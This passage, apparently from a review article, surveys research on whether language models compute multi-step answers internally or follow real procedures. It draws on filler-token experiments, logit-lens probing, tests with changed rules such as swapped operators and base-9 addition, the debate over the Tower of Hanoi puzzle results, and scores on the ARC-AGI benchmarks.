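A model with 99% accuracy on four-digit multiplication is very unlikely to have stored all 81 million products. Ordinary training on text and problems can therefore lead to a method for multiplication that Bai and colleagues' small network never found from answers alone. Qwen's two scores also fit the theory of what a single pass can do, because products of digits can be computed independently, while nested operations need each other's results.

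The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because Baherwani and colleagues used other companies' servers and couldn't control how the models were run. When they ran Qwen3.5 locally, it got 90.6% of the multiplications right instead of 99.3%. They switched off GPT-5.5's written reasoning, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that no other computation took place. This is worth checking because the score jumped from 23% to nearly 100% between two versions.

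### Working over meaningless tokens

Filler tokens, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, are the same for every problem and so carry no information about the one being solved. In 2023, Lanham and others replaced the written steps of commercial models with dots and found that the dots did not help. Newer models often benefit from filler. Greenblatt found that it raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51%.

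Filler such as counting could help because the model runs a full set of layers at every position, including those with filler, so it has more places to work on the problem. But filler doesn't let the model take more steps in sequence, as written steps do, because the next filler token is the same whatever the model has just computed.

A model may do better with filler without using the extra positions in this way. Baherwani and colleagues found that the kinds of filler that hurt Qwen3-235B most when the prompt had no solved examples helped it most when the prompt had ten. In one of their multiplication tests, filler still helped when its positions could not attend to the question. The model can't have worked on the problem at those positions, so the filler must have helped in some other way.

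Brauer and colleagues provide better evidence because they looked inside two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They used four kinds of problem:

| Problem | Example | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54%, 72% | – |
| Sum of two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21%, 24% | 27%, 36% |
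| Letter of a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61%, 70% | 69%, 75% |
| Equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31%, 61% | 18%, 36% |

Filler helped when it came between the question and the answer but made no difference when it came before the question, as one would expect if the model uses it to work on the problem.

The researchers then used the logit lens to read the activations at each filler position. For tungsten and carbon, the first atomic number (74) would typically appear at the first few positions and the second (6) at later ones. The sum (80) would appear in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek gave a wrong answer, both atomic numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing, so it had retrieved them but failed to add them.

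To test whether the model uses these values, they transplanted what attention reads at the filler positions from one problem to another. Suppose the original question is Mozart's age at death plus 93 (35 + 93 = 128), and the donor question is the same but for Beethoven, who died at 56. If the model relies on the filler, the transplant should shift its answer towards 149 (56 + 93). In 500 such pairs, the donor's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th among the possible next tokens. It became the model's answer in only 13% of cases, probably in part because the model could still read the original question. With equations, the transplant changed the answer in about 35% of cases but produced the donor's answer in only 6%.

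The effect of filler is clearest in the equations. The chain in the example runs from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and 164. Without filler, DeepSeek computes these values in order from lower to higher layers at the answer position. With filler, the values appear in the same layer order but across many positions. With written steps, each value appears just before the model writes it. Filler therefore seems to give the model more room for its usual single-pass computation, and a chain this short already fits into the available layers without it. This is good evidence that large models do hidden multi-step computation on problems that divide neatly into steps.

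### Measuring hidden work in minutes

*Think Fast*, by Gould and colleagues (2026), puts answers without written steps on a common scale. It covers more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks and compares models by how long the questions take people. The 50% time horizon is the length of question that a model gets right half the time. A standard way to estimate such a horizon is to fit an S-shaped curve such as

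$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b},$$

where t is the time a person needs, b controls how steeply accuracy falls, and h is the horizon, because P is one half when t = h. GPT-5.5's horizon is just over three minutes, and the horizon of the best models has doubled about once a year.

A task that takes a person three minutes may need far fewer sequential steps than that time suggests. A person might need about that long to multiply two four-digit numbers on paper, but Bai and colleagues' network did it with two layers. A three-hop question takes a person who knows the facts a few seconds, yet it is harder for most models. The horizon therefore depends on which tasks the benchmarks contain and how easily a network can do them in parallel. Memorisation could also raise it, since a model can retrieve a stored answer to a long problem as quickly as one to a short problem.

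Early informal tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at multi-hop questions without written steps. Machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka discusses rumours that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token. If so, it could take more sequential steps in one pass than it has layers. But OpenAI's chief scientist has said that Astra's computation is at most about twice as deep as GPT-4's, so looping could explain only part of the improvement.

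### Did training on written reasoning cause the improvement?

Developers changed the size, data and post-training together between GPT-4 and the newest models, so it's unclear which change raised the scores. The closest comparison is between Kimi K2 and its successor K2.5, which had additional training to reason in writing. Without filler or written steps, K2 got 27% of the sums of two facts and 18% of the equations right, and K2.5 got 39% and 31%. This fits the idea that such training also improves hidden computation, but K2.5 differs from K2 in other ways, and Brauer and colleagues didn't design the tests to compare them. K2 and DeepSeek V3 benefited from filler without any reinforcement learning on written reasoning, so a model doesn't need that training to use filler.

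More controlled experiments suggest that training a model on written steps doesn't automatically teach it to do those steps without writing them. Balesni and colleagues trained additional copies of Llama on their invented facts, leaving out the examples with written steps for one copy and all two-hop questions for another. The written examples greatly improved answers with steps, but direct answers were at chance in every version. Because none of the models could combine these facts directly, a small benefit might not have shown up.

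Karmim and colleagues found a narrower benefit from spelling out the middle step of two-hop facts in training text, which helped only when other text left that step for the model to supply. They added sentences about two-hop facts to the pretraining text of small models, then tested the models' direct answers about people who had appeared in such sentences. Accuracy was 2% when the sentences always named the person in the middle, 54% when they left that person out, and 68% when the text mixed both kinds.

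## Tests with longer problems, changed rules and new puzzles

To check whether a language model has learned a procedure, researchers change a problem so that the procedure still applies but memorised answers no longer help, then measure how far accuracy drops. For example, someone who has learned to add column by column can also add longer numbers, or add in base 9 once she knows that the digits stop at 8, but someone who has only memorised sums can't.

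A drop in accuracy can be hard to interpret, because people who know a procedure well also make mistakes when a calculation gets long or a rule changes. Checking whether a missing procedure would cause the model's particular mistakes helps.

### Three tests from 2023

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues tested models on multiplication and other problems with many dependent steps. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, but very few four-digit by four-digit ones. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplications, so they knew which ones it had seen. Its correct answers tended to be those whose partial calculations had appeared in the training data. They concluded that models match familiar pieces of a calculation instead of working through it systematically.

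They also argued that errors compound. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from a mistake, it gets T steps right with probability

$$p^T,$$

which approaches zero as T grows. This is true of any imperfect process, including a person with a pencil, and it doesn't limit how close p can get to 1. Newer models are far better at multiplication. In Baherwani and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 got nearly all four-digit products right without written steps.

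*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules of familiar tasks. Addition in base 9, for example, works as it does in base 10, except that a column carries at nine instead of ten. In 57 + 68, 7 + 8 makes one nine and six, so the units digit is 6 with a carry of 1. The next column, 5 + 6 + 1, makes one nine and three, so the answer is 136. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at two-digit addition in base 10 but much worse in base 9.

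In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4 was much better at decoding Caesar ciphers with the common shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. It also did better when the decoded text was an ordinary sentence than when it was an unlikely string of words. In a 2024 follow-up, they found that OpenAI's o1 was much better overall but still did worse on unlikely text.

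The difference in accuracy between shifts of 12 and 13 is good evidence against a general program for shifting letters. The lower accuracy on unlikely text is weaker evidence, because a model that combines a slightly unreliable procedure with knowledge of English would also do better on ordinary sentences, much as a person can guess the missing letters in "th_ c_t".

### Exchanging plus and minus

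In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed rules more systematically. They gave 11 models programs in a small C-like language, with formal rules for how each part of the language works, and asked for the final values of the variables. They then kept the programs the same but swapped the meanings of familiar symbols in the rules, such as + and −, * and /, or < and >.

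Take a program with two lines:

```
a = 7 + 2;
b = a - 3;
```

Under the usual rules, a is 9 and b is 6. With plus and minus exchanged, a is 5 and b is 8. A model that applies the new rule only to the first line gets b = 2, and one that applies it only to the second gets b = 12. Each of these wrong answers therefore shows which line the model worked out under the usual rules.

In another version, the researchers replaced the symbols with characters from a rare ancient script, whose meanings the model could learn only from the rules. The table gives accuracy on short programs written by people:

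| Model | No rules given | Usual rules | Exchanged meanings | Rare symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, with written steps | 81% | 77% | 8% | 56% |
| QwQ 32B | 93% | 98% | 71% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 94% | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 100% | 97% | 94% |

Most models did better with unfamiliar symbols than with familiar ones whose meanings had changed. Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that models often rely on what symbols usually mean instead of following the rules in the prompt.

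This is evidence that most of these models have no general interpreter that runs whatever rules it receives, but they may still have a program for addition. A model that answers b = 6 has added and subtracted correctly but chosen the wrong operation each time. Similarly, people who know their colours are slower and less accurate at naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour.

Accuracy also depended on the notation used for the rules. The table uses a notation called K. When the researchers wrote the same exchanged rules in a more detailed notation that breaks execution into smaller steps, QwQ's accuracy fell from 71% to 7%, while o3-mini's rose from 41% to 63%. Most models could match individual rules in both notations to their descriptions almost perfectly, so they could read the rules, but choosing one description out of five is much easier than applying many rules in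 a row.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to following the new rules. In the more detailed notation, it got 98% of final values right when the symbols' meanings were exchanged. But when it had to list every rule it applied and every intermediate state, only 35% of its lists were completely right, about the same as the 32% it got with the usual rules. Perhaps it rewrites "7 + 2" as "7 − 2" and then uses ordinary arithmetic, which would be sensible but differs from executing the formal rules one by one.

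Even Gemini did worse on random programs, which Thimmaiah and colleagues generated with software and which had a median length of 794 lines. Its accuracy on these was 69% with the usual rules and 26% with exchanged meanings. On programs translated from solutions to coding competitions, it scored 94% and 85%. Programs in the two sets run for about the same number of steps (medians of 190 and 180), so the number of steps can't explain the difference. The random programs are much longer as text and deeply nested, so Gemini may have lost its place, as CWM did with long Python programs. But exchanging the meanings lowered its accuracy by 43 points on the random programs and only 9 on the translated ones, which shouldn't happen if it follows any rules equally well.

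### The dispute over puzzles

The best-known tests with longer problems come from Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that they could make larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes

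$$2^n - 1$$

moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved small puzzles but almost none above a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, they began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near that point, they began to write fewer reasoning tokens, although they were well below the token limit. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities and have trouble with exact computation.

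Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied with three objections:

- **Output limits.** The solution to a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle may not fit into the model's maximum output, and models sometimes write that they are stopping to keep the answer short.
- **Impossible puzzles.** In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. With six or more pairs and a boat for three people, no solution exists, but the original test counted these cases as failures.
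- **The form of the answer.** When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they almost always wrote a correct one. This was a small preliminary test.

The objection about impossible puzzles was right, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those puzzles. They point out that models mostly failed even with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve.

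Output limits explain much less of the failures. By Lawsen's own revised calculation, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and the models failed with well below that number. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves. Stopping early to save space, as Lawsen suggests the models did, would cut the list of moves short without causing a wrong move.

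Writing a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi doesn't show that a model can carry out the steps itself, because the model could have memorised the code. The puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the solution appears many times in training data.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so each answer could be short, but the model still began to fail at about eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it was reliable with 100 pairs and a boat for four people, but weak with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

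The 100-pair puzzle takes 197 trips, but the player only has to repeat a simple pattern. One pair can stay in the boat, take another pair across and come back for the next, which makes 99 trips over and 98 back. With five pairs and room for three people, no such pattern works from start to finish. Gemini can therefore write a long sequence of moves if each one is easy to determine, so length alone doesn't explain its failures.

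### Does a sudden collapse show that there is no procedure?

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended these tests to nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Accuracy again fell sharply beyond a certain puzzle size, often by more than 50%. They conclude from this sudden drop that the models use brittle heuristics, arguing that a model that relies on patterns should collapse suddenly, while one with a real algorithm should get worse gradually.

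That doesn't follow, and the formula for compounding errors, which they also use, shows why. Suppose a model knows the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi perfectly but makes a random slip once in 1,000 moves:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

This looks like a collapse when plotted against the number of disks, even though the model is equally reliable on every move. Utsho and colleagues' collapse threshold can't show that a collapse is real either, because they define it as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, and every falling curve has such a point.

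But a constant error rate doesn't fit Shojaee and colleagues' results. A model that made a mistake about once in 40 moves, regardless of the number of disks, would complete the 31 moves for five disks less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of the five-disk puzzles. Its first mistake also came earlier with 12 disks (before move 50) than with ten (after move 100). So its moves must become less reliable as the puzzle gets larger, even near the start. Perhaps the model has partly memorised the solutions for small puzzles, which are common online. Shojaee and colleagues offer a similar explanation for River Crossing, where examples with more than two pairs are probably rare.

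### Random slips and repeated mistakes

To find out why long tasks fail, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed the need to plan. The model gets a list of words, each with a number. It then receives one or more words at a time, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. If the chance of getting each step right is always p, the model completes a task half the time when the number of steps is

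$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point per step can therefore make a model useful for tasks ten times as long.

When models had to answer directly, they became less reliable as the task went on. Even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models tested, completed fewer than half of the 15-step tasks. Part of the cause was the model's own mistakes. When researchers put more wrong totals into the earlier conversation, the model made more errors on later steps, even though the researchers scored each step from the total before it. A model trained to continue text plausibly may continue a series of wrong answers with another one, which an ordinary program wouldn't do.

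Models that wrote out their reasoning did not have this problem. They could also do many more steps in a single response: over 100 for DeepSeek-R1, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and over 2,100 for GPT-5. DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built from, couldn't do four without written steps. Sinha and colleagues argue that models fail at long tasks because they don't execute the plan correctly, rather than because they can't reason. This fits the finding that supplying the algorithm for a puzzle doesn't help. But unreliable execution is still evidence against a latent program.

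Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, separated random slips from repeated mistakes. They used Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which n red and n blue pieces swap sides by sliding or jumping, which takes

$$(n+1)^2 - 1$$

moves. They gave models the strategy and asked for one move at a time, each in a separate conversation that showed only the current position. Earlier mistakes and long texts could no longer confuse the model. They also asked several times for each move and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead, which removes most random slips.

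GPT-5.2, set to low reasoning effort, produced an odd pattern:

| Pieces of each colour | Moves | Solved with voting | Solved with LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

GPT-5.2 failed with 15 pieces but succeeded with 16, because its mistakes were concentrated in a few positions. A model that made only random mistakes would get steadily worse as the number of pieces grew. In some positions with 15 pieces, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong move more than half the time, so voting made a wrong move more likely. Other models had trouble with different positions. In the Tower of Hanoi, errors were rarer and more evenly spread.

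This is much better evidence than a falling success rate that the model isn't following an exact procedure. The prompt gave the strategy, and the same rule applied in every position, but the model consistently misapplied it in some of them. In the LEAD method, when the votes disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current and the previous position. But starting one move earlier was often enough for the model to find the right move in a hard position. GPT-5.2 seems to have a mostly sound method that fails in particular positions, somewhat like the models in which reliable and faulty components compete to close parentheses.

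More recent models still fail on tasks that require enough exact steps. In Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, the model has to reconstruct a hidden formula one term at a time. Each term is true when three particular switches are all on. Every example shows the switch settings, which terms are active, and whether an odd number of active terms are true. If the answer is "odd", the unknown term must be true when four known terms are true, and false when five are. From 32 such examples, the model has to work out which of 220 possible sets of three switches makes up the unknown term.

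With 15 known terms, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 10 out of 10 problems and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 6. With 127 known terms, each solved 3 out of 100. When they could write and run code, Sol solved 50 out of 50 and Opus solved 49.

A model could know the method and still fail this badly. About 64 of the 127 known terms are active in a typical example, and a single mistake changes whether the total is odd or even. A model that evaluates each term correctly 99% of the time would get only about 64% of examples right, compared with 50% for random guessing.

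Koplow and colleagues also tested whether models can carry out a correct program that they wrote themselves. Two smaller Qwen models first solved a problem by writing and running code. The researchers then switched off code execution and gave the models the next problem, with the successful program still in the conversation. Accuracy was no better than guessing, even after three chances to revise the answer.

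### Puzzles that nobody has seen before

Testers can't easily tell whether a problem is new to a model. Shojaee and colleagues give an example from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 problems than on those from 2024, but models did worse, which suggests that some of the 2024 problems were in the models' training data.

ARC-AGI, the series of puzzles that Chollet began in 2019, is an attempt to avoid this problem. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so a stored solution to one should not help much with another. Chollet believed that models can only fetch stored programs, and if so, they should do badly on these puzzles.

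For several years, language models did poorly on Chollet's ARC puzzles. GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 close to 0% and GPT-4o 5%. Then, in December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. Writing for ARC Prize, Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough and said o3 could combine stored programs into a new one, which he thought earlier models could not do.

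Chollet suggested that o3 searches through many possible chains of thought, each a program in natural language, probably using another model to judge which ones are promising. He saw two weaknesses. These programs can't be run like code, so a model has to judge their quality, and its judgement may fail on unfamiliar problems. He also thought the system depended on chains of thought that human experts had written.

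Chollet presented this as speculation, and the published figures can be explained without an elaborate search. OpenAI used 6 attempts per puzzle in the cheaper setting and 1,024 in the more expensive one. Both settings used roughly 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra computation went into more attempts, not longer ones. DeepSeek-R1 has since shown that a model can learn to write long chains of thought mainly through reinforcement learning, so human examples are less necessary than he assumed.

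The scores also had other possible explanations. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Simple programs that try many combinations of operations could already solve up to half of the puzzles. A high score therefore shows that a system found the right rules, but not how it found them. o3 also failed on some puzzles that are easy for people, which is hard to explain if it had a general method.

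ARC-AGI-1 is now almost solved. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% in 2026, at about 50 cents per puzzle. In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them, while the best model at release scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, gives two scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models and says it isn't claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

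These scores are strong evidence against the claim that systems built on language models cannot handle new kinds of task. They are much weaker evidence about Chollet's original claim, which concerned what a model can do by fetching a program and applying it. Astra can write out its reasoning, try an action, see what happens and revise its plan, so it can build the new program in its text over many forward passes. The two harnesses used the same model but scored 37 points apart, so a score can depend heavily on what the surrounding software keeps available to the model.
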